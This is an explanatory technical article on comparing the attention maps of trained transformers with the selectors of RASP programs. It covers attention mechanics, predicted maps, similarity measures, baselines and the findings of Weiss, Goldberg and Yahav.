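# Comparing the attention patterns of trained transformers with the selectors of a RASP program

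## Attention heads and RASP selectors

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes a vector of numbers for each position in the sequence. Information passes from one position to another only through attention heads. For each input, every head produces a square table of weights that specify how much each position draws on each of the others.

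*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. One kind of RASP function, the selector, returns a true/false table of the same shape as an attention head's table of weights. The selectors in a RASP program for a task, such as reversing a string, therefore specify which positions a transformer would read from if it ran that program. Researchers can train a transformer on the same task and compare its heads' tables with the selectors' tables.

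### One attention head, step by step

At each position *i* the network holds a vector x_i, which at first encodes only the token and its place in the sequence. Every later component adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream is the only input to later layers.

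An attention head has four matrices of learned weights: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. With the first three it computes three vectors at every position, the query, the key and the value. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* determine how much *i* reads from *j*. The value at *j* is what *j* passes on. In symbols:

```
q_i = W_Q x_i      k_j = W_K x_j      v_j = W_V x_j

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d
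A[i][j]     = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))
r_i         = Σ_j A[i][j] v_j
new x_i     = x_i + W_O r_i
```

The first step scores every pair of positions by taking the dot product of query and key and dividing it by √d, where *d* is the length of those two vectors. Vaswani et al. (2017) introduced this division in the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, because they suspected that dot products of long vectors grow large enough to stall training.

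The second step is the softmax, which turns the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose the query at some position scores 2, 0 and 0 against three keys. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The third step uses these weights to average the values. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the result would be about 13.2. In the last step, W_O maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the vector at the query position.

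The matrix A is the head's attention map on that input. Its rows are query positions, its columns are key positions, and each row sums to 1.

A layer usually has several heads that run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer, each with queries and keys of length 64, on a residual stream 512 numbers wide. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the layer sums the outputs of its heads and adds the total to the residual stream. A feed-forward network then transforms the updated vector at each position and adds the result to the stream. It applies the same function at every position and uses no information from other positions.

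Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which stops each position from reading later ones. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become exactly zero. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP to describe the transformer encoder, which has no such mask. This matters in the example below, where the first position has to read from the last.

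### The map and what travels along it

On a given input, a head's attention map A depends only on the query and key matrices, because the score expands to x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j / √d. The head's output is Σ_j A[i][j] (W_O W_V) x_j, where the product W_O W_V determines which part of the vector at *j* the head copies and in what form it arrives at *i*. Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of source tokens as "completely separable" from the choice of what to move. Replacing W_V with any other matrix of the same size would leave the head's own map unchanged, although it might change the maps of heads in later layers, which read the altered residual stream.

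The attention map, the part of a head that is compared with a RASP selector, is also easier to inspect than the value side. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) contrasts the map, which anyone can plot and read directly, with the value side, a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name.

### The language

A RASP program manipulates sequences of length *n* and matrices of size *n* by *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. It has two kinds of function. An s-op (sequence operator) turns the input sequence into another sequence of the same length, and a selector turns it into a true/false matrix. The basic s-ops are `tokens`, which returns the input itself, and `indices`, which returns the positions counted from zero:

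```
tokens("hey")  = [h, e, y]
indices("hey") = [0, 1, 2]
```

Elementwise operations build new s-ops by applying the same calculation at every position, using only the values at that position. For example, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3] on "hey". The calculation can also include a condition. An s-op that keeps the token at even positions and writes a dash elsewhere turns "hello" into "h-l-o".

RASP represents an attention head with two functions, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes an s-op of keys, an s-op of queries and a matching rule such as ==, < or >. For each query position, it marks every key position whose key value satisfies the rule. `aggregate` takes the resulting selector and an s-op of values and, for each query position, averages the values at the marked positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and the first two positions are marked, the output is 15. If only one position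 is marked, RASP passes its value along unchanged, so programs can move letters as well as numbers.

A selector row may also mark no positions, in which case `aggregate` returns a default value. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2025), a set of teaching slides named after the 2021 paper, gives an example using `select(indices, indices+1, ==)`, which points each position to its right-hand neighbour. Aggregating the tokens of "abc" with this selector and "!" as the default gives [b, c, !], because the last position has no right-hand neighbour. Softmax can't produce an empty row because the weights in each row must sum to 1.

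Programs can combine selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`. They can also use `selector_width` to count, for each query position, the keys that a selector marks. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` connects each position with all positions holding the same token. Applying `selector_width` to this selector on "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the frequency of each letter. Weiss and colleagues build `selector_width` out of `select` and `aggregate`, so counting also requires attention heads.

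The correspondence with the transformer runs as follows.

| In RASP | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| s-op | information in the residual stream, one value per position |
| `tokens`, `indices` | the initial encoding of tokens and positions |
| elementwise operation | feed-forward network |
| selector | attention map, set by W_Q and W_K |
| `aggregate` | weighted sum of values, with W_V and W_O |

RASP closely reproduces two features of attention. Its matching rule takes one key value and one query value at a time, just as an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. Each `aggregate` averages with equal weights, which a head can approximate by giving all selected keys similar scores and all the others strongly negative ones. Softmax can also produce unequal weights, as in the numerical example above, which an ordinary selector cannot express.

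*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that takes a RASP program and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. The compiler translates each selector into the product of the query and key matrices and each `aggregate` into the product of the value and output matrices, so the compiled network also separates where a head reads from what it moves. The compiler accepts a slightly narrower language than the original RASP (it rejects combinations such as `or` between selectors), but with some rewriting Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the 2021 paper.

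### Reversing "hey"

The program for reversing a string takes three lines:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1;
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==);
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens);
```

The s-op `length` repeats the length of the input at every position, so on "hey" it returns [3, 3, 3]. The first line subtracts the indices and then 1 from `length`, which gives [2, 1, 0]. Each value is the index of the position equally far from the other end of the input.

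In the second line `indices` supplies the keys and `opp_index` the queries. A key matches when its index equals the query value:

| Query position | Query value | key 0 (h) | key 1 (e) | key 2 (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (h) | 2 | F | F | **T** |
| 1 (e) | 1 | F | **T** | F |
| 2 (y) | 0 | **T** | F | F |

The third line outputs the token that each row selects. Row 0 marks only the last column, so the first output is "y". Row 1 marks the middle column and gives "e", and row 2 gives "h", so the result is "yeh". A causal mask would block the top-right cell, so no single head could implement this selector.

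The s-op `length` uses a second selector, because RASP computes it with attention. Every position selects every position and averages a sequence that has a 1 at index 0 and 0 elsewhere. On "hey" the average of [1, 0, 0] is 1/3, and its reciprocal is the length, 3. `opp_index` depends on `length`, and `flip` depends on `opp_index`. Weiss and colleagues place each `aggregate` in a layer after everything it depends on, so the program needs two layers with one head each. The head in the first layer reads uniformly from the whole input, the feed-forward network after it computes `opp_index`, and the head in the second layer performs the flip.

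### Rows and columns

The 2021 paper is inconsistent about whether a selector's rows correspond to keys or queries. Its informal overview defines the selection matrix as S[i][j] = p(k[i], q[j]), where p is the matching rule, so the rows correspond to keys. In its worked examples and its definition of `aggregate`, which computes each output from one row, the rows correspond to queries.

The `flip` matrix is symmetric about its main diagonal and looks the same either way, so it cannot reveal the difference. Another example from the paper can. The selector `select(indices, indices, <)` marks, for each position, the positions before it:

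```
examples in the paper        formula in the paper
(rows are queries)           (rows are keys)

F F F                        F T T
T F F                        F F T
T T F                        F F F
```

Weiss and colleagues print the left-hand matrix. Averaging `indices + 1` ([1, 2, 3]) over the positions each row selects gives [0, 1, 1.5], the output they report. The right-hand matrix would give [2.5, 3, 0]. A reader who followed the formula would expect a head that reads backwards to read forwards, and would wrongly record a mismatch.

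From here on, as in the examples, rows are queries, columns are keys, and S[i][j] = p(k[j], q[i]). Lindner and colleagues order their matrices the same way, as do Rush and Weiss in *Thinking Like Transformers*, a 2023 tutorial that reimplements RASP in Python. The tutorial's version adds up the selected values by default instead of averaging them.

### From possible programs to trained models

A RASP program, together with a compiler, establishes that some setting of a transformer's weights solves the task. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce errors on examples, and it may end somewhere else entirely. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows how wide the gap can be. In RASP it takes two short lines:

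```
ones   = length * aggregate(select_all, 1 if tokens=="1" else 0);
parity = ones % 2;
```

Yet when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on parity, the models failed to fit even their training data. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of training. Predictions that a task would be easy failed much more often than predictions that it would be hard. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this partly to the reliance on handcrafted constructions that training may not find.

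Success at a task also doesn't show how a network works, because it can reach the right answers by a method its programmer never considered. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) note that the theoretical results show that transformers can implement RASP-like computations, but not that trained models do so in a form people can understand. They translated small trained models into D-RASP, a dialect with softmax selectors. They often recovered short programs from models that also handled inputs longer than those in training, but none from models that failed on longer inputs.

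Comparing attention maps with selectors starts from the program. A selector is a function that specifies a matrix for every input, so a head that implements `flip` should put its weight on the diagonal from top right to bottom left, whether the string has three letters or fifty. For a transformer that has learned to reverse strings, like those Weiss and colleagues trained, the comparison tests whether one head shows this pattern and another attends uniformly to the whole input to find the length.

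## Deriving the predicted map and scoring a match

To convert a selector into attention weights, count each T as 1 and each F as 0, then divide every row by its total. The result is the predicted map, the attention map a head would show if it carried out the selector exactly. With S for the selector and P for the predicted map:

```
P[i][j] = S[i][j] / Σ_m S[i][m]
```

The `flip` selector marks one key per row, so its predicted map on "hey" has a single 1 in each row. `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks each position and everything before it, which spreads the weight more widely:

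```
selector        predicted map

T F F           1     0     0
T T F           1/2   1/2   0
T T T           1/3   1/3   1/3
```

Compiled transformers come very close to these equal weights. Lindner and colleagues give each selected key a score of 1 and every other key a score of 0, then multiply the scores by 100 before the softmax. An unselected key then gets e^-100 times the weight of a selected one, which is effectively zero.

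### Masks and combined selectors

If the trained model has a causal mask, the mask goes on the selector before the division. Masking after the division would leave rows that sum to less than 1.

A mask can also change what the program computes. The s-op `length`, for instance, needs every position to average over the whole input. Lindner and colleagues point out that it stops working under a causal mask, because position *i* then averages over only *i* + 1 positions. On "hey", it returns [1, 2, 3] instead of [3, 3, 3]. Anyone testing a masked model first has to check that the candidate program still solves the task with the mask on.

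When a program joins selectors with `and` or `or`, the Boolean operation also comes before the division. *Thinking Like Transformers* combines `flip` with `load1`, a selector that marks position 1 in every row. On "hey", `load1 or flip` gives:

```
selector        predicted map

F T T           0     1/2   1/2
F T F           0     1     0
T T F           1/2   1/2   0
```

Averaging the two predicted maps would give the same answer here, but only because each selector marks one key per row. If one selector marked keys 0 and 1 and another marked key 2, their `or` would predict 1/3 on each key, while the average of their maps would be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

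Some well-defined predicted maps are hard for one head to produce. The obvious way to combine two selectors inside a head is to add their scores, so that a key gets 2 if both selectors mark it, 1 if only one does and 0 otherwise. After the scores are multiplied by 100, nearly all the weight goes to the keys that scored 2. This is correct for `and`, but it is wrong for `or` whenever some keys satisfy both conditions and others only one, because all of those keys should get equal weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that when two selectors read unrelated variables, a single head can produce their `or` only in special cases. An earlier feed-forward layer can avoid the problem by computing pairs of values for the head to compare, but this requires many more dimensions.

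In D-RASP, the RASP dialect into which Huang and colleagues translate trained models, an `aggregate` can combine selectors only by adding their scores. It then applies one causal softmax to the sums, so the weights need not be equal. The predicted map of a D-RASP program is the output of that softmax, with no division by a count.

### Rows that select nothing

`select(indices, indices, <)` marks no keys for position 0, since nothing comes before it. A causal mask can also empty a row, as it does with the first row of `flip`. The formula for the predicted map would divide by zero for such a row. RASP's default value doesn't fix this, because the softmax weights in each row must sum to 1.

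Many transformers read a BOS token, a special token at the start of every input. Lindner and colleagues make it mandatory in their compiler and give it a score of 1/2, between the 1 of a selected key and the 0 of an unselected one. After the multiplication by 100, nearly all the weight in a row goes to the selected keys, or to BOS if there are none. For two selectors joined by `and`, BOS scores 3/2, which is higher than the score of a key that satisfies only one of the conditions. The predicted map therefore has a 1 in the BOS column for every row with no selected key.

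There is some reason to expect the same of trained models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which one token of each input is a trigger. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding BOS, at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its weight on BOS at every non-trigger position. If the head left weight on ordinary tokens there, it could only output zero by making their values close to zero, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. ReLU attention can solve the task with no weight on BOS because its weights need not sum to 1. Ran-Milo also trained one-layer models, which behaved as the proofs predict, attending strongly to BOS with softmax and almost not at all with ReLU.

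The result is weaker for deeper models. At least one layer must put nearly all its weight on BOS at some non-trigger position, but the result does not establish which layer. BOS is therefore a sensible but uncertain prediction for the empty rows of a particular head.

Empty rows can also inflate a score, because a head that always attends to BOS matches all of them regardless of the selector. Scoring them separately is safer. If the input has no BOS token, RASP makes no prediction for these rows, so they should be left out.

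### Counting with one attention weight

To count selected keys, `selector_width` has to work with averages, and an average doesn't normally reveal how many things went into it. The construction in *Thinking Like Transformers* gets the count from the weight on a single known position:

```
light0 = 1 if indices == 0 else 0;
or0    = sel or select(indices, 0, ==);
x      = aggregate(or0, light0);
width  = 1/x - 1;
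```

Suppose the input starts with BOS and the selector `sel` marks *w* other keys in some row. Adding position 0 brings the number of selected keys to *w* + 1, so each gets a weight of 1/(*w* + 1). The s-op `light0` is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, which means that its average is simply the weight on position 0:

```
x = 1/(w + 1)    so    w = 1/x - 1
```

The attention head computes x, and the feed-forward network after it does the inversion and subtraction.

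Weiss and colleagues write the BOS token as §. For `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on "§aab", with position 0 added, the predicted map and the counts are:

| Query position | § | a | a | b | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (§) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (a) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (a) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 (b) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first "a" puts 1/3 on each of §, itself and the second "a", so its count is 1/(1/3) - 1 = 2. Under a causal mask, it could not attend to the second "a", so it would put 1/2 on § and 1/2 on itself. Its count would then be 1, the number of "a"s so far.

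The trained head should be compared with the selector that includes §. The selector written in the program, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, would predict (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) for the first "a", giving no weight to the § column, which encodes the count.

Without BOS, position 0 holds an ordinary token that the selector may already select. On "aba" the correct counts are [2, 1, 2]. The first "a" selects positions 0 and 2, so adding position 0 changes nothing. The "b" selects only itself, so adding position 0 gives it two keys. Both rows therefore put a weight of 1/2 on position 0, although their correct counts are 2 and 1.

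Weiss and colleagues fix this with another selector, `sel and select(indices, 0, ==)`, which marks position 0 only if `sel` also marks it. Aggregating `light0` with this selector gives 1 for the "a" and the default value 0 for the "b". Adding these values to 1/x - 1 gives the correct counts, 2 and 1. The new selector has a different attention map from `or0`, so the count needs a second head.

### Measuring similarity

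Suppose that in a trained model the first "a" of "§aab" has the attention row (0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10). The prediction is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Writing *a* for the trained row and *p* for the predicted one, four common measures of their similarity are:

```
IoU              = Σ_j min(a_j, p_j) / Σ_j max(a_j, p_j)
total variation  = ½ Σ_j |a_j - p_j|
squared distance = Σ_j (a_j - p_j)²
Jensen-Shannon   = ½ Σ_j a_j ln(a_j / m_j) + ½ Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / m_j)
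                   where m_j = (a_j + p_j) / 2
```

IoU stands for intersection over union. The smaller of the two weights in each column are 1/3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.833. The larger ones are 0.40, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.10, which add up to 1.167. Dividing the first sum by the second gives an IoU of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses this measure, with sums taken over all the cells of a map at once, to score programs written to fit the heads of language models.

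Total variation is the share of the row's weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. The four differences are 0.067, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.10, and half their sum is 0.17. Because both rows sum to 1, the smaller weights always add up to 1 minus the total variation and the larger ones to 1 plus it:

```
IoU = (1 - total variation) / (1 + total variation)
```

The same holds for a whole map if total variation is averaged over the rows. The two measures always rank maps in the same order, so reporting both adds little.

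The squared distance in the example is 0.028. Summed over every cell of a map, it is the squared Frobenius distance, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) use in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* to compare the maps of separately trained models. The mean squared error in *Thinking Like Transformers* is the average instead of the sum. Weiss and colleagues use it as a training penalty that pushes heads towards the selectors' patterns, multiplied by 100 because it is so small. A small squared distance can be misleading when attention is spread out. Two rows that each divide their weight equally among 50 keys, with no key in common, have a squared distance of only 0.04, although their total variation is 1, the maximum.

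Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of the two rows with their average. It runs from 0 for identical rows to ln 2, about 0.69, for rows with no overlap. (Some software uses base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1.) In the example it is 0.042. It is especially sensitive to weight where the prediction is zero. The 0.10 on "b" accounts for about four fifths of the divergence but less than a third of the total variation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, use it to compare the attention maps of trained models with those of simplified versions.

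TransformerLens already has a function for this kind of scoring, documented in its *transformer_lens.head_detector module*. It compares a head's map with any pattern the user supplies, using either absolute differences or cell-by-cell multiplication. Multiplying by a true/false matrix and adding up the results gives the weight on selected keys, 0.90 for the example row. That number does not depend on how the head divides its weight among those keys, so a row with all its weight on § would score a perfect 1. The function can also leave BOS out of the comparison. This is useful for a head that puts its weight on BOS when it has nothing to select, but for a counting head it would remove the weight that encodes the answer.

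### Why a score needs baselines

An IoU of 0.71 sounds respectable until one computes it for a head that ignores the tokens. A uniform row, with 0.25 on each of the four positions, scores 0.60 against the same prediction. The comparison can also go the other way, with "attend equally to everything" as a rival prediction for the trained row:

| Rows compared | IoU | Total variation | Squared distance | Jensen-Shannon |
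|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained and predicted | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| uniform and predicted | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.096 |
| trained and uniform | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

The uniform row describes the trained row better than the selector does on three of the four measures, and the selector does better only on squared distance. Researchers should choose the measure before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would let them reach either conclusion.

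Much of the trouble comes from the short input. If a selector marks *k* of *n* keys, a uniform row has an IoU of k/(2n - k) with the prediction. This is 0.60 for 3 keys out of 4, but about 0.03 for 3 out of 50. Longer inputs with narrow selectors therefore make the hypotheses much easier to tell apart. A selector that marks every key, like the one in `length`, predicts a uniform map at any length, so the uniform baseline is useless for it.

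Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with three simple alternatives. The first spreads attention uniformly over the positions a head can attend to. The second puts each row's full weight on a column chosen at random for that row, and the third puts every row's full weight on the same randomly chosen column. For models with a BOS token, it makes sense to add a fourth map with all its weight in the BOS column, since many heads in language models attend mostly to the first token.

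Untrained networks provide a different kind of baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks produce plausible results on networks with random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomly weighted network with the same architecture and testing whether the trained network does better.

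For attention maps, this check matters most when the predicted map is uniform. If the initial weights are small, all scores start near zero and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. An untrained head may then match the selector that `length` uses very well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating an untrained network is a weak test. A trained head that follows some other rule may also pass it.

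### Reading the count from the trained row

None of these measures shows whether the head's output would give the right answer. The trained row has a weight of 0.40 on §, so the formula in `selector_width` gives 1/0.40 - 1 = 1.5, but the correct count is 2.

The model might still answer correctly, because later layers don't have to use that formula. In the example row, § gets 1.6 times as much weight as each "a". If that ratio were constant and the head ignored all other letters, a feed-forward network could recover the exact count by computing 1.6(1/x - 1).

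The weight on "b" makes this harder. Each "b" gets 0.4 times as much weight as an "a". If the same ratios held on other inputs, the weight on § for an "a" would be

```
x = 1.6 / (1.6 + w + 0.4u)
```

where *w* is the number of "a"s and *u* the number of other letters. On "§aaaab" this gives 1.6/6, or 0.27. On "§aabcdefg" it also gives 1.6/6, although the count is 2 instead of 4. A later layer with access only to x could not tell the two apart. It could if it also had the length of the input. The attention map alone doesn't settle which of these things the model does.

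Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing outputs. Their match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the extracted program and the original model make the same predictions at every position that counts in training. They accept a program when its match accuracy is at least 90%. Unlike the map scores, match accuracy tests the whole program at once, so it can't show which head corresponds to which selector.

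### Setting up the comparison

A single input, even a long one, is weak evidence because different selectors can agree on it. Suppose a rival selector marks §, the current position and its immediate neighbours. For the first "a" in "§aab", it selects §, "a" and "a", as the counting selector does. In "§aba", the first "a" should attend to the last position if the head matches tokens, but to the "b" if it attends to neighbours. The test set should contain many inputs on which rival selectors differ. It should also vary in length, since on strings of one fixed length `flip` looks the same as a memorised list of position pairs.

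Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) base an experiment on such disagreements in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using only strings on which two rules gave the same answer. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other requires proper nesting. They then tested which rule each model had learned, using strings like "))((())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested.

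Researchers should fix the rule for pairing heads with selectors before looking at the test maps. Li and colleagues label a head as tracking nesting violations only if a single attention threshold separates violating from non-violating positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. For a RASP program, a workable rule is to pair each selector with a different head, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total score on one set of inputs, and to keep that pairing for all later tests.

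Searching for the best match raises scores by itself. With 5 selectors and 12 heads there are 60 comparisons, and a few may look good by chance. A large pool raised scores in the work of Hayes and colleagues, who wrote a program for each head and then searched the entire collection for the best fit. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best fit was a program written for another head, and choosing it raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61. They take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe several heads. But the best of many scores is not comparable with the score of a selector chosen in advance, so an untrained baseline should go through the same search, with its best head for each selector compared with the trained model's best head.

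The pairing must also follow the order of the layers. In the reversal program, the head that finds the length must be in an earlier layer than the head that performs the flip. Two excellent matches in the opposite order would not support the program. The exact layer numbers matter less, because a trained model may have more layers than the program needs. Not every `aggregate` needs its own head, because *Thinking Like Transformers* allows aggregations with the same selector in the same layer to share one.

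After the pairing is fixed, the scores should come from inputs that were not used to choose it, including some that differ in kind from those that were. Friedman and colleagues trained models on nested brackets and then simplified the vectors that determine attention. Keeping only four dimensions of the keys and queries preserved nearly all the model's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the simplified model departed considerably from the original, and its attention maps matched less well too. Li and colleagues found something similar with their labels. Heads that tracked violations on strings like those in training did so on the new strings 77% of the time.

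Finally, the comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds. Li and colleagues trained 270 models, 15 for each combination of settings, using five random initialisations and three orderings of the data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they followed different rules, which gave different answers on other strings.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models on a bracket task from 40 random initialisations and measured how far apart their attention maps were on the same input. The average squared distance was 2.20 for models with positional information, 2.27 for models without it, and 2.85 for completely random maps. Because models that all do the task well can vary this much, a report should give the scores for every seed, including those in which no head matched.

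## What Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found in trained models

The paper that introduced RASP was the first to compare trained attention maps with selectors. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks, and checked whether the heads' attention maps resembled the programs' selectors. They plotted the maps as heatmaps and judged the resemblance by eye, without similarity scores or baselines.

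A RASP program compiles to a definite number of layers and heads, which gives an upper bound on the size of transformer needed for the task. Weiss and colleagues mainly tested whether models of that size could learn the task and whether smaller ones could too. They also tested whether a model could learn to follow a given program if its training rewarded attention maps that matched the program's selectors.

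### Eight tasks

The tasks include reversing a string and computing a histogram, which gives the frequency of each token. The histogram counts as two tasks because Weiss and colleagues ran it with and without a BOS token, and the two versions need different programs. Double histogram counts, for each token, how many different tokens have the same frequency. In "§abbc", "a" and "c" each occur once, so both get a 2, while "b" gets a 1 because it is the only token that occurs twice. The most-frequent task lists the distinct tokens from most to least common and fills the remaining places with §.

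Dyck-1 is the language of correctly nested brackets of one kind, and Dyck-2 is the same with two kinds. At each position the model outputs T if the brackets so far are balanced, P if later brackets could still balance them, and F if no later brackets could.

For each task, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers of the size the program compiles to, varying the learning rate and its decay rate. The residual stream was 256 numbers wide. They trained each model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 50,000 sequences of length 0 to 100, with another 1,000 sequences as the test set. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the four models. If a program needs more heads in some layers than in others, the table gives the largest number of heads needed in any layer.

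| Task | Example | Layers | Heads per layer | Best accuracy | Maps match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | abc → cba | 2 | 1 | 99.99% | partly |
| Histogram, BOS | §aba → §212 | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| Histogram, no BOS | aba → 212 | 1 | 2 | 99.97% | no |
| Double histogram | §abbc → §2112 | 2 | 2 | 99.58% | no |
| Sort | §cba → §abc | 2 | 1 | 99.96% | no |
| Most frequent | §abbccddd → §dbca§§§§ | 3 | 2 | 95.99% | no |
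| Dyck-1 |()) → PTPTF | 2 | 1 | 99.67% | no |
| Dyck-2 | ([) → PPF | 3 | 1 | 99.85% | no |

The best model was more than 99.5% accurate on seven of the eight tasks, but the attention patterns fully matched the RASP program's selectors only on the histogram task with BOS. On six tasks, the heatmaps showed no evidence that the models had learned the programs.

A task can have several RASP programs, and a "no" in the last column applies only to the one that Weiss and colleagues compared. They wrote two for Dyck-2. The first uses only standard RASP. It numbers the brackets at each depth to match each closing bracket with its partner, and compiles to four layers with up to two heads each. The second adds an operation called `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the keys a selector marks. This lets the program match each closing bracket with the latest opening bracket at the same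 depth, and it needs only three layers with one head each. The table uses the second program.

The method also limits what an apparent match between an attention pattern and a selector can establish. In tech-srl's *rasp-exps* (2021), the code for these experiments, a script plots attention heatmaps for one trained model and one input sequence, such as "abcde". A reader can see which cells are bright, but can't easily tell a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.3.

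### Histograms and reversal

For the histogram with BOS, Weiss and colleagues show the program's selector and the trained head on the input "§aabbaabb". Each "a" should put 1/5 of its attention on the BOS token § and 1/5 on each of the four "a"s. The trained head closely matches this pattern, although it was trained only to produce correct outputs.

The input works well for identifying which tokens the head selects, because the copies of each letter lie in two separate groups, and a head that attended to neighbouring positions would look different. It is less useful for checking the count, because both letters occur four times. The test data didn't include many large counts either. Weiss and colleagues drew the letters at random from an alphabet of 26, so even in a string of length 100, a token has on average only 4.8 occurrences, including itself.

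Without BOS, the program needs a second head to handle position 0. The trained models were almost as accurate as before, at 99.97%, but their attention maps no longer matched the program's selectors, as they had fully done with BOS. Weiss and colleagues do not describe what the two heads did instead.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav judged by eye that the second-layer head in the model trained on reversal corresponds "perfectly" to `flip`. The first-layer head attends more to the last position in the sequence, whereas the program attends equally to every position to compute `length`.

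Attending to the last position is a reasonable way to find the length. The program needs `length` only to compute `length - indices - 1`, and `length - 1` is the index of the last position. A head could find it by giving later positions higher scores. Suppose the scores on "hey" are 0, 3 and 6:

```
weights:           0.002   0.047   0.950
indices:           0       1       2
weighted average:  1.95, which rounds to 2
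```

Subtracting each position's index from 2 gives [2, 1, 0], the query values that `flip` requires. This is one possible mechanism, and Weiss and colleagues report only that the head tends to attend to the last position. An ordinary selector could not pick out the last position in the first layer, because whether a position is last depends on the rest of the input, and a matching rule takes only one key value and one query value. The operation `select_best` could do it by keeping the key with the highest index.

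The heatmap for reversal comes from a single five-letter string, so it doesn't rule out a memorised list of position pairs. The model's accuracy partly compensates for this, since it reversed strings of up to 100 tokens almost without error using only two heads. If the first head always attends mainly to the last position, it can't bring a different token to every position, so the second head must move most of the tokens to their new positions at every length.

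### Sorting with one layer

The RASP program for sorting uses two layers. The first counts, for each token, how many tokens should come before it, with equal tokens kept in their original order. In "cab", the counts are 2 for "c", 0 for "a" and 1 for "b", which are the tokens' positions in the sorted output. In the second layer, each position reads from the token whose count equals that position's index. The program works for an alphabet of any size.

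The trained models did not need the second layer. One-layer models reached 99.0% accuracy on average, and 99.9% with two heads, compared with 99.8% for models of the predicted size. Weiss and colleagues plotted the one-layer models' attention and found it relatively uniform. They concluded that the models had learned a form of bucket sort, which counts how often each token occurs and writes out that many copies of each in order.

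On "§caba", for example, a uniform head gives each of the five positions a weight of 1/5. If the values encode which token is at each position, the head's output contains the share of each token:

```
token            §     a     b     c
share            0.2   0.4   0.2   0.2
share / share§   1     2     1     1
```

Since § occurs exactly once, dividing each other token's share by the share of § gives that token's count. There are two "a"s, one "b" and one "c", so positions 1 and 2 should output "a", position 3 "b" and position 4 "c". The feed-forward network can compute this at each position without further attention. The method needs a fixed alphabet because the model must store a count for every possible token. These models had an alphabet of 100 tokens to sort and 256 numbers at each position to store the counts in.

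A uniform attention map is weak evidence by itself, but it is considerably stronger here because the model has only one layer. Each position has access only to its own token, its index and the output of the attention heads. If attention is uniform, every position receives the same average of the values, and the model can sort correctly from that average only if it contains the counts. The argument is weaker if the attention is only "relatively" uniform, because small differences in the attention weights could also carry information.

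Other one-layer models sort differently. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model without feed-forward networks and found that each head covered a different part of the range of numbers. Huang and colleagues extracted a sorting program from a trained model that outputs the sorted list one number at a time. Each output number attends mainly to the smallest input number larger than itself, which is the next number to write.

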